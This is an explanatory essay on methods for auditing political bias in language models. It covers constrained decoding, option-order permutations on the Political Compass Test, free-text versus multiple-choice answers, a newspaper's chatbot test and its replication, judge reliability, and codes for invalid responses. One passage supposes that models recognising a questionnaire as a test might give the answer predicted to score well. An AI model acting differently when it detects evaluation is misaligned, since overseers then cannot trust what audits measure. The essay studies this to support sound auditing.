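How much a low α matters depends on which tokens hold the other 0.90. If most of it is on "Negative", the mask has only changed the capitalization, and the auditor should add that variant to the list. If it is on "The", the model was about to write a sentence, which might have ended in a different label. If it is on the first word of a refusal, the mask has produced an opinion that the model would not have given.

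A low α can also distort a comparison between groups. Suppose the three labels have probabilities of 0.57, 0.285 and 0.095 with a left-wing name in the sentence, and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 with a far-right name. After masking, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for both politicians, and the usual coding gives both an expected score of −0.50. The audit reports no gap, even though without masking the model would have answered with one of the labels 95% of the time for the left-wing politician and 10% of the time for the far-right one.

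An auditor with access to the probabilities should therefore record α for every prompt and compare its average across political groups. Recording α requires a pass without the mask. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses such a pass to calculate a model's confidence in its answers, because constrained decoding rescales the probabilities at every position.

α can also be high. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), models rated general statements about kinds of things, and nearly all the probability fell on valid answers for every model and question. Solved examples can also raise α. Haller and colleagues found that a prompt with their 60 answered questions put more of the probability on "yes" and "no" than a prompt that only asked the question.

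### Labels longer than one token

If every label is a single token, masking preserves the ratios between the labels' probabilities. "Negative" was twice as probable as "neutral" before masking (0.06 to 0.03) and still is afterwards (0.60 to 0.30). With labels of several tokens, the ratios can change, because the software masks and rescales at each token without accounting for how likely the model is to go on to complete a valid label.

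Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, show this with a model that writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A rule allows only sequences with exactly one 1, which leaves 001, 010 and 100. These are equally probable without the rule, so each should have a probability of 1/3 with it.

Masking gives a different result. Both digits are possible at the first position, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 1, the only valid ending is 00, and 100 receives the whole 1/2. After a 0, two sequences are still possible, so 001 and 010 get 1/4 each. In general, masking divides a label's probability by the feasible mass at every token along its path:

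P(label after masking) = P(label) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

All three sequences start with a probability of 1/8. For 100 the masses are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which gives 1/8 ÷ 1/4 = 1/2. For 001 they are 1, 1 and 1/2, which gives 1/8 ÷ 1/2 = 1/4.

The distortion can be much larger in practice. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and Li (2025) asked a model to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix. The model gave the highest probability to matrix_rank, a command that no longer existed in that version of the software, and 19.21 percent to the correct command, linalg.matrix_rank. The mask allowed "matrix" because some valid commands start that way, but then blocked "rank", which had 99.59 percent of the probability at that point. This raised the probability of matrix_power, an unsuitable command, from 0.20 to 57.70 percent.

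Questionnaire answers can have the same problem, since "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" share a first word. Suppose the model starts its answer with "strongly" 50 percent of the time, "disagree" 30 percent and "agree" 20 percent. After "strongly", it continues with "oppose" 90 percent of the time, "disagree" 8 percent and "agree" 2 percent. The mask blocks "strongly oppose" because it is not on the list. The table compares the shares that the four permitted answers should have with those that masking produces.

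| Answer | Share implied by the model's probabilities | Share after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Disagree | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Agree | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Strongly agree | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Masking has raised the share of extreme answers from 9 to 50 percent, which would move the model's coordinates on the Political Compass Test even though its opinions are the same. The auditor can avoid this by computing the probability of each complete label without a mask, then rescaling the probabilities once. The auditor can also give each answer a one-token code, such as A, B, C or D, but models also favor some letters over others.

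### Numeric labels and constrained decoding in the sentiment audit

Elbouanani and colleagues tried two alternatives to their standard format. One replaced the word labels with the numbers −1, 0 and +1. The other used constrained decoding to force the models to select one of the permitted answers. Neither improved F1, and some scores fell. The aggregate patterns of bias were similar, so the researchers kept the simpler format.

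This is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size, because the paper gives no separate figures for these variants. Left–right gaps of 0.10 and 0.20 could both count as a similar pattern.

The comparison was also narrow, because the standard prompt already demanded a single word and each of its nine examples ended with a one-word answer. Most of the probability was presumably on the three labels before masking, which would leave the mask little to change. The result suggests that masking adds little to a strict instruction, but it doesn't show whether a strict instruction gives the same measured bias as a free reply.

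### Does restriction make the answers worse?

Several studies have found that models do worse when they must answer in a fixed format, but researchers disagree about why. Some think masking the tokens that would break the format leads the model to produce text it would rarely produce otherwise. Others think the prompt lowers performance because the model has to attend to the format while it works on the problem.

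Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of the mask by testing the same prompts with and without the mask. They compared free-form answers with 72 combinations of six open models, three reasoning tasks and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). Performance changed significantly in 39 combinations. In 36 of these, the change appeared when the prompt only requested the format, and in the other 3 it appeared only with the mask. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6.

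Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, however, lost little or no accuracy on the reasoning tasks when the prompt requested a format but no mask was applied, and they sometimes improved. With a mask, GPT-5.4 nano still had trouble in formats other than JSON, and its accuracy on mathematics problems in XML fell by 59 points. A recent model may therefore follow a format request without difficulty and still perform badly under a particular mask.

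Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that masking does no harm if the prompt, the expected format and any preceding reasoning stay the same. Their proof uses the formula for longer labels, in which masking divides the probability of the correct answer by feasible masses that are never greater than 1, so that probability cannot fall. In the sentiment example, if "negative" is the correct label, its probability rises from 0.06 to 0.60.

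The proof assumes that the list of allowed answers includes the correct one and that an answer the scoring program cannot extract counts as wrong. In experiments with eleven open models, masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format were the same. For example, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 60.7 to 66.1 percent on a task of joining the last letters of several names.

This is consistent with the example from Li and colleagues, in which an unsuitable command became the most probable. The correct command also became slightly more probable, rising from 19.21 to 20.12 percent, as the proof requires, but most of the probability that the mask removed from the unavailable command went to a wrong one. By Nguyen and colleagues' measure, the result was no worse, since the unavailable command would have counted as wrong anyway. The difference matters to an auditor, however, who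 can see and count invalid responses but would include wrong labels in the average without noticing them.

Reddy and colleagues present the strongest case against masking, but their comparison changes more than the mask because the model also wrote an unrestricted draft before giving its masked answer. On school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.2 to 39.0 percent. Without a draft, one model answered 27 when asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. The right answer is 14, and 27 is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step. The model may have needed to write out the remaining steps, which a fixed format prevents whether or not software enforces it.

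These results suggest that the request for a format and the lack of room to reason usually matter more than the mask. The wording inside the format also matters. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) changed only the name of a JSON field that the mask forced models to write, from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 81.3 to 89.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 60.5 to 48.5 percent for Llama 3.2 3B.

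All of these tests concern mathematics, science, logic, writing or code, not politics. Judging the sentiment of one sentence takes fewer steps than solving an equation, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller. The proof applies only to tasks with gold labels, because a questionnaire about the model's own views has no correct answer. The proof also doesn't show how masking affects the gap between groups. If the feasible mass is 0.9 for left-wing names and 0.3 for far-right names, masking can raise accuracy for both groups and still change the difference between them.

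An auditor can still reuse the experiments' design by running the same items with a free reply, with a format request, and with the request plus a mask, then comparing the political gaps. Le's result suggests that an audit using JSON should treat the field names as part of the prompt, since a field called "bias" could affect the answer differently from one called "label".

### Label wording and option order

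Labels that mean the same thing can produce different answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for a tendency to agree, which is common in human surveys, and instead found a tendency to answer "no", even where "no" meant agreement. In English, replacing the options A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to B by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern, so a correction developed in English may not work in other languages. The models tested were already a generation behind when the paper appeared.

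Translation can accidentally introduce differences in wording. In the sentiment audit, the Russian prompt lists one word for "negative" (*otritsatelnoye*) but requires another (*negativnyy*) in the answer. A program that accepts only one of these words would reject some correct replies, and a mask would force the model to use whichever word the auditor chose.

The order of the options also matters. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half of its survey prompts. Phi-3-mini favoured options later in the list, so its average answer differed by about 0.20 between the two orders on a scale from 0 to 1. Phi-3-mini is a small model, and larger ones may be less affected.

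A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) presented every item of a social-bias test in three rotated orders. The overall rate at which the model declined to choose varied by only 0.21 percentage points across the orders, but on 7.8 percent of the items, the model switched between declining and answering when only the positions changed. If those items are unevenly spread across political groups, the overall average will not show it.

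When answer options are lettered, a model may favour a position, such as the first line, or a letter, such as A, wherever it appears. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reports that researchers still disagree about which preference is stronger. Neither telling the model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason first removes the bias. For commercial models that return only text, *GYROval* concludes that the only workable remedy is to repeat each question with the options rearranged.

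An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can instead estimate how much the model favours each letter and divide that preference out. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested this correction on multiple-choice questions. The answers became less skewed toward the favoured letters, but the share that changed with the order of the options hardly fell. The correction can therefore make a model's answers look balanced while many of them still depend on that order.

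### The four-way permutation

Debevc and colleagues rearranged the answer options in the Political Compass Test and scored the answers by token probability. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 prompt configurations for each model and setting. Each prompt ended with the valid answer keys, which were capital letters, lower-case letters or numbers starting from one or zero. The researchers ran the model once per prompt and read the scores of the four keys at the last position. They converted these scores into probabilities that sum to one, and used the probabilities to compute the expected coordinates.

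This protocol removes the randomness of sampling tokens and the need to interpret prose. It also keeps more information than a single chosen answer, since a model split between "agree" and "disagree" gets a score between the two. But the calculation includes only the four keys, so the coordinates do not show how much total probability the model gave them. As with masking, a position that looks clear could be based on a small share of the model's probability.

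To cancel preferences for letters and positions, the researchers used four arrangements, each in about 75 of the 300 configurations. With capital letters they look like this:

| Position | Standard | Labels reversed | Keys reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: Strongly disagree | A: Strongly agree | D: Strongly disagree | D: Strongly agree |
| 2 | B: Disagree | B: Agree | C: Disagree | C: Agree |
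| 3 | C: Agree | C: Disagree | B: Agree | B: Disagree |
| 4 | D: Strongly agree | D: Strongly disagree | A: Strongly agree | A: Strongly disagree |

A model that always chooses A gives "strongly disagree" in two arrangements and "strongly agree" in the other two. The same is true of a model that always chooses the first line. In both cases the answers average out to the centre of the chart.

Without this step, a nonpolitical habit can look like an ideology. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picks the first option in the standard order would score about (0.0, +4.36), well into the authoritarian half of the chart. The economic score is zero because agreement moves it right on nine propositions and left on nine. The social propositions are split 31 to 12, so giving the same answer to all of them leaves 19 with nothing to offset them. Each of those 19 moves the score by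 about 0.235 (half of 0.47), for a total of about 4.5, close to the reported figure.

The size of this error is more certain than its direction. Törnberg and Schimmel coded the propositions by hand and found more where agreement is the right-wing answer, which suggests that a model disagreeing with everything should not look authoritarian. In either direction, an error of more than four points is larger than many of the differences that audits report between models.

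The permutation also helped to show that Gemma 3 1B was not really answering the questions. It chose one of the two "strongly" options on about 79 percent of the economic propositions, which might suggest firm views, but only 50 percent of its answers pointed toward the libertarian left, exactly what a model that ignored the propositions would score. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of answers pointing that way was 71 percent on the economic axis and 70 percent on the social axis, so its lean is hard to explain by the letters or positions of the options.

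The method does not correct a preference for an option's meaning, such as a tendency to choose "agree" wherever the word appears. Correcting that preference still requires propositions worded in both directions.

The same idea works for a sentiment audit. Elbouanani and colleagues randomised the order of their examples but always listed the labels as negative, neutral and positive. Rotating the list so that each label appears once in each position would triple the number of prompts, but a subset of sentences would be enough to see whether the political gap changes. As with the order of the examples, every politician should get the same set of label orders.

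### Do first-token probabilities match the written answer?

Token-probability scoring assumes that the model would write the label with the highest probability at the first position. This is often false if the model starts its reply with "My answer is" or "Sure". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models did not match their written answers to public-opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. *Look at the Text* (2024) found similar mismatches on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the written answers were generally more accurate.

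Those models are old, but some newer ones still have the problem. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable answer on 95 to 99 percent of the items, while OLMo did so on as few as 58 percent for some questions. Nearly all the probability was on valid answers, so a high feasible mass does not guarantee that the written answer matches the most probable one. Part of the mismatch may be technical. The first token of a written number does not always begin the most probable number, and for some models the written and scored prompts were split into tokens slightly differently.

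*Survey Response Generation* (2025) suggests, as a possible remedy, adding a fixed opening such as "My answer is" and reading the probabilities after it. Debevc and colleagues tested a related method. They let the model write a free answer, then added a phrase such as "Final answer key:". When the text stated a clear position, the most probable key matched it in 95.0 percent of cases. Agreement was only 75.3 percent for Gemma 3 1B and 88.0 percent for Gemma 3 4B, but at least 90.4 percent for the other main variants. These figures show that the keys can recover a position the model has already written down, but not that the model would have chosen the same key without writing first.

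An auditor who plans to use token probabilities should also let the model write its answers to a few hundred of the same prompts and compare them with the most probable labels, separately for each political group. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, the mismatches do little harm when they are spread evenly across groups, but they could create or hide a gap between groups if most of them involve far-right politicians.

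## Letting the model answer in free text

A fixed list of labels prevents a model from explaining, hedging or arguing both sides. In a free-text audit, the model answers in its own words, and the auditor then decides whether the text leans left, right or neither way. This resembles ordinary chatbot use and allows neutral answers, but any mistakes in classifying the text become part of the measured bias.

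### Why auditors use free text

Röttger and colleagues base their argument on the purpose of an audit. Much of the concern about political bias is that chatbots may influence users through the essays, summaries and advice they write. A model might choose "agree" for a proposition about taxes and still write a balanced essay on the subject when a student asks for one. The Political Compass Test also has no neutral option, although models often reply neutrally when the prompt does not press them to choose.

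Another possible problem with questionnaires is that models can recognise them as tests. Chalkidis (2026) points out in *Templated or fully synthetic?* that a question with listed options looks like a benchmark, and that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with some reliability. A model that recognises a test might give the answer it predicts will score well. Chalkidis did not test whether models do this with political questions.

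Free text alone does not make an audit realistic. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023) pointed out that outside researchers cannot see what people ask chatbots, so they have to guess which prompts would reveal real effects. For some tasks, free text is also unnecessary. People who use a sentiment classifier want a label, so a one-word answer is realistic, and researchers can check it against gold labels. The case for free text is strongest for audits of what chatbots write about politics.

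### The Political Compass Test as opinion pieces

Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to respond to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in ten everyday situations, such as writing a blog post, speaking on a podcast or answering a reporter in the street. This produced 620 texts per model. For each proposition, they compared the majority answer across the ten free-text prompts with the majority answer across ten multiple-choice prompts.

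The majority answer changed from "agree" to "disagree" on 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and on 23 for Mistral 7B, and never changed from "disagree" to "agree". Most changes moved the models to the right on economic questions and toward the libertarian side on social ones. The table gives the reported percentages and the counts they imply.

| Model | Propositions changed | Economic changes toward the right | Social changes toward libertarian |
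|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 19 | 66.6% (4 of 6) | 84.6% (11 of 13) |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 70.0% (7 of 10) | 69.2% (9 of 13) |

The economic shift is based on few propositions. Across both models, 11 of 16 changes went to the right, and 16 coin tosses would give at least 11 heads about one time in ten. The social shift is harder to attribute to chance, since 20 of 26 changes went in the direction of the shift, although the two models may have changed on some of the same propositions, in which case the changes are not all independent.

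Both shifts could also occur if a model simply disagreed more often in free text, without any change in its politics. Every change went from agreement to disagreement, so its direction on the chart depends only on the wording of the proposition. Disagreeing that "land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold" moves a model to the right, and disagreeing with "an eye for an eye and a tooth for a tooth" moves it toward the libertarian side. The experiment also can't show whether multiple-choice prompts encouraged agreement or requests for an opinion piece encouraged objections.

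The free-text prompts also restricted the model's answers. Each one told the model to take a "clear stance" by agreeing or disagreeing, which made the two formats comparable but removed much of the room for neutrality that free text is supposed to allow. Even so, GPT-3.5 took neither side in 8.7 percent of its free-text replies, compared with 1.9 percent of its multiple-choice replies. The free-text share would probably have been higher without that instruction.

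Free-text answers were somewhat more stable across prompts than multiple-choice answers. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions in free text and 23 in multiple choice, while Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 10 in free text and 14 in multiple choice. The researchers caution that this may only reflect the models' tendency to disagree in free text, since a model that nearly always disagrees has few chances to contradict itself.

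To classify the replies, the researchers showed GPT-4 each one with its proposition and asked it to say in one word whether the reply agreed or disagreed. They counted any other answer from GPT-4 as "neither". Two of the researchers also labelled 200 replies by hand, 100 from each model, and judged that 158 disagreed, 32 agreed and 10 did neither. GPT-4 matched these labels for 99 percent of Mistral's replies and all of GPT-3.5's.

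This is strong evidence that GPT-4 could classify texts that take a side, as these prompts demanded, but weak evidence about ambiguous texts, because the sample contained only ten of them. The labels also do not distinguish "agree" from "strongly agree", so the free-text answers give no coordinates to compare with those from the multiple-choice test.

### Writing first and choosing afterwards

Debevc and colleagues kept the four-point scale in their "answer-then-classify" method, in which the same model writes an answer and then chooses the option that matches it. They used the method only in English.

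Compared with scoring the keys directly, ordinary chat changed the coordinates by −0.65 points on the economic axis (further left) and −0.72 on the social axis (more libertarian), but both confidence intervals include zero. When the Qwen 3 models reasoned at length before answering, the differences grew to −1.91 and −1.54. All four figures are rough because only 12 prompt configurations per model appeared in both the direct and the chat experiments.

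A larger comparison suggests a smaller effect of reasoning. Debevc and colleagues compared matched chat runs of the Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning moved the economic coordinate 0.33 points to the left (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.56). The social coordinate moved an average of 0.20 points toward the libertarian side, but the interval includes zero. These averages include runs in which the model played a political persona, so they do not contradict the larger figures, but they are a reason not to rely on those larger figures.

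Results were also less sensitive to the prompt with reasoning. The typical spread of the social coordinate across prompts was 0.56 times as large as without it. The average position also moved, so the narrower spread doesn't mean that reasoning measured the same position more precisely. The runs with reasoning also used different temperature settings and allowed longer outputs, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

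On the economic axis, free text moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to the right in one experiment, but appeared to move the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to the left in the other. The cause is unclear because the experiments used different models, prompts and scoring rules. Still, an auditor evidently cannot convert multiple-choice scores into free-text scores by adding a fixed correction.

Debevc and colleagues found 95.0 percent agreement between the written stance and the chosen key, but this figure does not cover texts that weigh both sides without choosing, which are the hardest to place on a four-point scale. Phrases from a list of hedges appeared in 28.6 percent of the explanations, though a match could reflect either real uncertainty or ordinary qualification.

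### Limits on length and genre

A free-text prompt can restrict the answer almost as much as a list of labels, as a 2026 Washington Post test of six chatbots shows. The newspaper asked each chatbot political questions and recorded whether the reply contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The table gives the share of replies with only left-leaning arguments, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

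| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The results cover 180 replies, or 30 per model. With so few replies, GPT-5.5's 80 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and Claude and Grok differ by only one reply.

The model replied in free text, but a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) limited each reply to 30 words. It also required ninth-grade language and prohibited using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. Thirty words is about two sentences, which leaves little room to argue both sides.

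Another analyst, a critic of the test, repeated it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and removed these restrictions in stages. The percentages are consistent with 150 replies per model at each stage, or five replies to each question.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5, left-leaning only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same system prompt | similar to the original | 38.0% |
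| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |

The word limit accounted for most of the drop in Claude's share. For GPT-5.5, the rest of the system prompt mattered more, although it contained no political instructions. When the analyst tested the prompt's sentences separately, the one about the title seemed to have more effect than the one about reading level, perhaps because "essay" suggests a text that argues for one side. The differences between sentences were within the margin of error, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

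Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its replies under the same 30-word limit, so the limit does not make one-sided answers inevitable. Some real products also give very short answers, so what a model leaves out when space is short is worth measuring. The 80 percent figure may therefore describe GPT-5.5 fairly under that prompt, but it greatly overstates how often the model gives one-sided answers to the same questions without the prompt. GPT-5.5 remained more one-sided than Claude at every stage, so the ranking of the two models was more robust than either model's percentage.

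The analyst also kept the format the same but removed some questions, leaving only those on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. In the runs without a system prompt, this lowered the share of left-only replies from 34.0 to 15.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 9.3 percent to zero for Claude.

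The excluded questions accounted for 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only replies and all 14 of Claude's. It is reasonable to exclude a question if most Republicans reject its supposedly right-wing answer, but the 30 percent threshold is only one of many possible cutoffs. Comparing the original 80 percent with the final 15.8 percent would mix the effect of changing the prompt with the effect of changing the set of questions.

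### Presenting both sides is not neutrality

A reply can include arguments from both sides and still favour one. The analyst had two newer models rescore the replies to the remaining questions by a stricter standard, which counted any preference for the left-leaning arguments and any failure to take the right-leaning ones seriously. By this standard, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's replies showed some leftward preference, although only 15.8 percent had presented the left-leaning side alone. For Claude, the figures were 29.5 percent and zero.

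A third standard was based on the overall leaning of each reply, including its evidence, framing and conclusion. By this standard, 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's replies were left of centre, most of them moderately so, and 10.5 percent were solidly left. For Claude, 81.1 percent of replies were even-handed. The prompt and replies were the same each time, so the difference between 15.8 and 72.6 percent for GPT-5.5 comes entirely from the scoring rule.

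Framing can favour one side even when two texts contain the same information. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* gives the example of a speech that was well received but included controversial claims. A sentence about the speech sounds more favourable if it ends with the reception than if it ends with the claims. The researchers used the judge's scores for matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, to calculate a percentage for how consistently a model treated the two sides.

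On this measure, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5 percent (higher scores mean more consistent treatment). The Washington Post test put the same two models at opposite ends of its ranking. The tasks differed, since the matched prompts asked the model to take a positive or negative position on a subject, but the contrast shows that a model can reliably present both sides without treating them alike.

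A model can score high on balance by being equally evasive about everything, so the researchers also measured how directly and substantively the model helped with each request. GPT-5.5 scored 76.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.8 percent on helpfulness. An audit of free text needs a similar measure.

Some auditors may not want balance on every question. The Decoder objects that a few of the right-leaning positions in the Washington Post test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so presenting both sides would misrepresent the facts. An auditor who agrees should separate questions of fact from questions of value before collecting any replies, because separating them afterwards would let the auditor choose the questions that give the preferred result.

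### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading developers have published open-ended tests that define bias in different ways. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for the company's own models. According to Tech Edition (2025), the test covers 100 topics, with five versions of each question, ranging from liberal to conservative and from neutral to emotionally charged. OpenAI gave these prompts to GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of GPT-5.

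This design helps to show where a political lean comes from. If a model volunteers a political opinion in reply to a neutral question, the lean is probably its own. If it does so only after a slanted question, it may be following the user. But OpenAI did not publish the full list of prompts, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly or check whether the liberal and conservative versions are equally provocative.

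Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead tests whether a model treats opposing requests alike. A model passes if it gives both sides equally detailed, engaged and well-argued help. Anthropic tested six models with thousands of prompts on hundreds of political positions. eWeek's news article *Anthropic* lists the share of prompts on which each model was even-handed and, for some models, how often it acknowledged opposing views.

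| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not listed |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not listed |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about equally often, yet their scores for even-handedness differed by 28 points. A model that writes a strong one-sided essay for whichever side the user requests can be even-handed across a pair of opposing requests, even though neither essay is balanced. The Washington Post's rule, which applies to each reply separately, would label both essays one-sided. An auditor comparing published results therefore has to check whether each study scored single replies or pairs.

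### Templates and realistic prompts

The wording of an open-ended prompt can itself add a political lean. Many audits build their prompts from templates such as "Write an essay about X", where X is an issue or a claim. One example is IssueBench, a set of templated writing requests based on real chat logs. Chalkidis extended IssueBench to requests for information and for the model's opinion, and compared templated prompts with real ones and with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from detailed instructions and real examples.

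The comparison covered immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three international conflicts. The user was neutral in some prompts and favoured one side in others. The comparison used 2,700 templated prompts and 2,700 written by Claude, because there were too few real prompts of some kinds. On immigration, for example, the chat logs contained 44 requests for an opinion from users on one side and only 10 from users on the other.

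Three people then ranked sets of three prompts, one of each kind, by how likely a real user was to have typed them. They put the real prompt first in 39.2 percent of cases, the one written by Claude in 36.1 percent and the templated one in 24.7 percent. When three language models did the same task, the gap between the templated prompts and the most realistic kind was 29.5 points, about twice the gap in the human rankings. If models do answer recognisable tests differently, the problem affects templates more than human readers would realise.

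Chalkidis found that templated and Claude-written prompts gave systematically different estimates of the same model's political position. The difference was clearest for neutral users, where the templated prompts made the model seem to lean toward the side the inserted phrase expressed. This is probably because a template needs a phrase such as "climate change is severe", and even a neutral question built around that phrase presents one side's claim. An auditor could then mistake a lean caused by the prompt for the model's own.

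Nobody knows the model's true position, so this result does not prove that the Claude-written prompts gave the correct estimate. The case for them is that they looked more realistic and made the intended stance clearer. Human annotators scored 0.97 at identifying the stance in them, compared with 0.69 for templates, though they identified the topic slightly less often in the Claude-written prompts. The model that writes the prompts may also have a political lean, so an auditor should check that the prompts for both sides are equally forceful. If an audit uses templates, phrasing each claim in both directions would at least show how much of the result depends on the inserted phrase.

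### Checking the judge

The judge is the person or program that classifies the texts, and its accuracy determines how far the auditor can trust a free-text score. Auditors usually check the judge by having people label a sample of the texts without seeing its labels, then comparing the two sets of labels. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In the sample from Röttger and colleagues, a program that always answered "disagree" would have been right 79 percent of the time.

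Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two human annotators agreed on 195 of the 200 replies, or 0.975. The three labels had shares of 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05, so chance agreement is 0.79² + 0.16² + 0.05² = 0.65. This gives a kappa of about 0.93, which matches the reported value. The auditor should calculate kappa for the human annotators before the judge, because if they cannot agree with each other, there is no clear standard for the judge to meet.

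Sample size limits what the check can prove. If a judge makes no errors on n texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For the 100 replies from GPT-3.5, that is 3 percent. In the replication of the Washington Post test, the analyst labeled 30 texts without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on all 30, so the judge's error rate could still be as high as 10 percent.

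Errors do most damage when they differ between the groups under comparison. Let s be the share of left-leaning texts that the judge recognises and f the share of other texts that it wrongly calls left-leaning. The share it reports is then:

reported share = s × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Suppose 50 percent of one model's texts and 30 percent of another's are truly left-leaning. If the judge recognizes 90 percent of left-leaning texts (s = 0.90) and mislabels 5 percent of the others as left-leaning (f = 0.05), it reports 47.5 and 30.5 percent, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 17 points. If f is 0.20 for the second model, perhaps because its style is harder to read, the judge reports 41 percent for that model and the gap falls to 6.5 points. The auditor should therefore estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model, political group and prompt format.

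The replication shows how the measured effect of a format can depend on the judge. One of its two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched 178 of the newspaper's 180 labels. The other, Claude Fable 5, disagreed with the newspaper more often, mostly on replies written without the word limit. It labeled some of these replies as presenting both sides because they mentioned right-leaning ideas, even when they gave those ideas little weight. With Fable 5's labels, removing the word limit would probably have seemed to reduce one-sidedness even more.

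A second judge from another company is a useful check, especially when a developer tests its own model. In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge even-handedness, although it was also one of the models being tested. The appendix describes a check in which GPT-5 judged 250 of the prompts. The two judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Part of the disagreement was over the definition of even-handedness, and better instructions to the judge could reduce it.

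*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge during training and GPT-5.5 to measure the results, because judges differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias. Other leading models ranked the tested models in the same order, so a ranking can be more reliable than the percentages behind it. Agreement between model judges does not replace human labels, though, because the judges may share a bias.

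Shared bias is a realistic concern because a judge's task can resemble the audit. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models label the same sentence more negatively when it names a far-right politician, and a judge that rates the tone of a text about a politician could make the same error. To test for this, the auditor can replace the politician's name with a neutral placeholder or the name of a politician from the other side, and see whether the judge changes its label. This works only if the rest of the text does not reveal who the person is.

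Human judges have political views too, so the annotators should come from more than one side. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers. This is more convincing than if only one party had perceived it. The account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business includes an answer about the death penalty that readers perceived as left-leaning, which mentioned fairness and the value of life but not victims' families or deterrence. A judge that scored only tone could miss such an omission, so its instructions should list the main arguments that a balanced answer to each question would contain.

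## Counting and treating invalid responses

Some replies fit none of the labels, however good the parser or judge is. Auditors often delete these invalid responses and compute the score from the rest. Deleting them changes which sentences and politicians the score covers, so auditors need to know how many replies are invalid, why, and which political groups they concern.

### A coding scheme

Six codes cover most invalid responses.

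| Code | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Format error | "The sentiment is positive", when the program accepts only one word | The program cannot read a usable answer |
| Label in the wrong language | "Négatif" in reply to an English prompt | The program does not recognise the word |
| Empty or cut-off reply | A blank, or a text that stops at the token limit | The model did not finish its answer |
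| Refusal | "I can't assist with that request" | The scale has no place for declining |
| Statement of no opinion | "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" | The scale has no place for lacking a view |
| Two-sided answer | Arguments for and against, with no conclusion | The scale has no place for balance |

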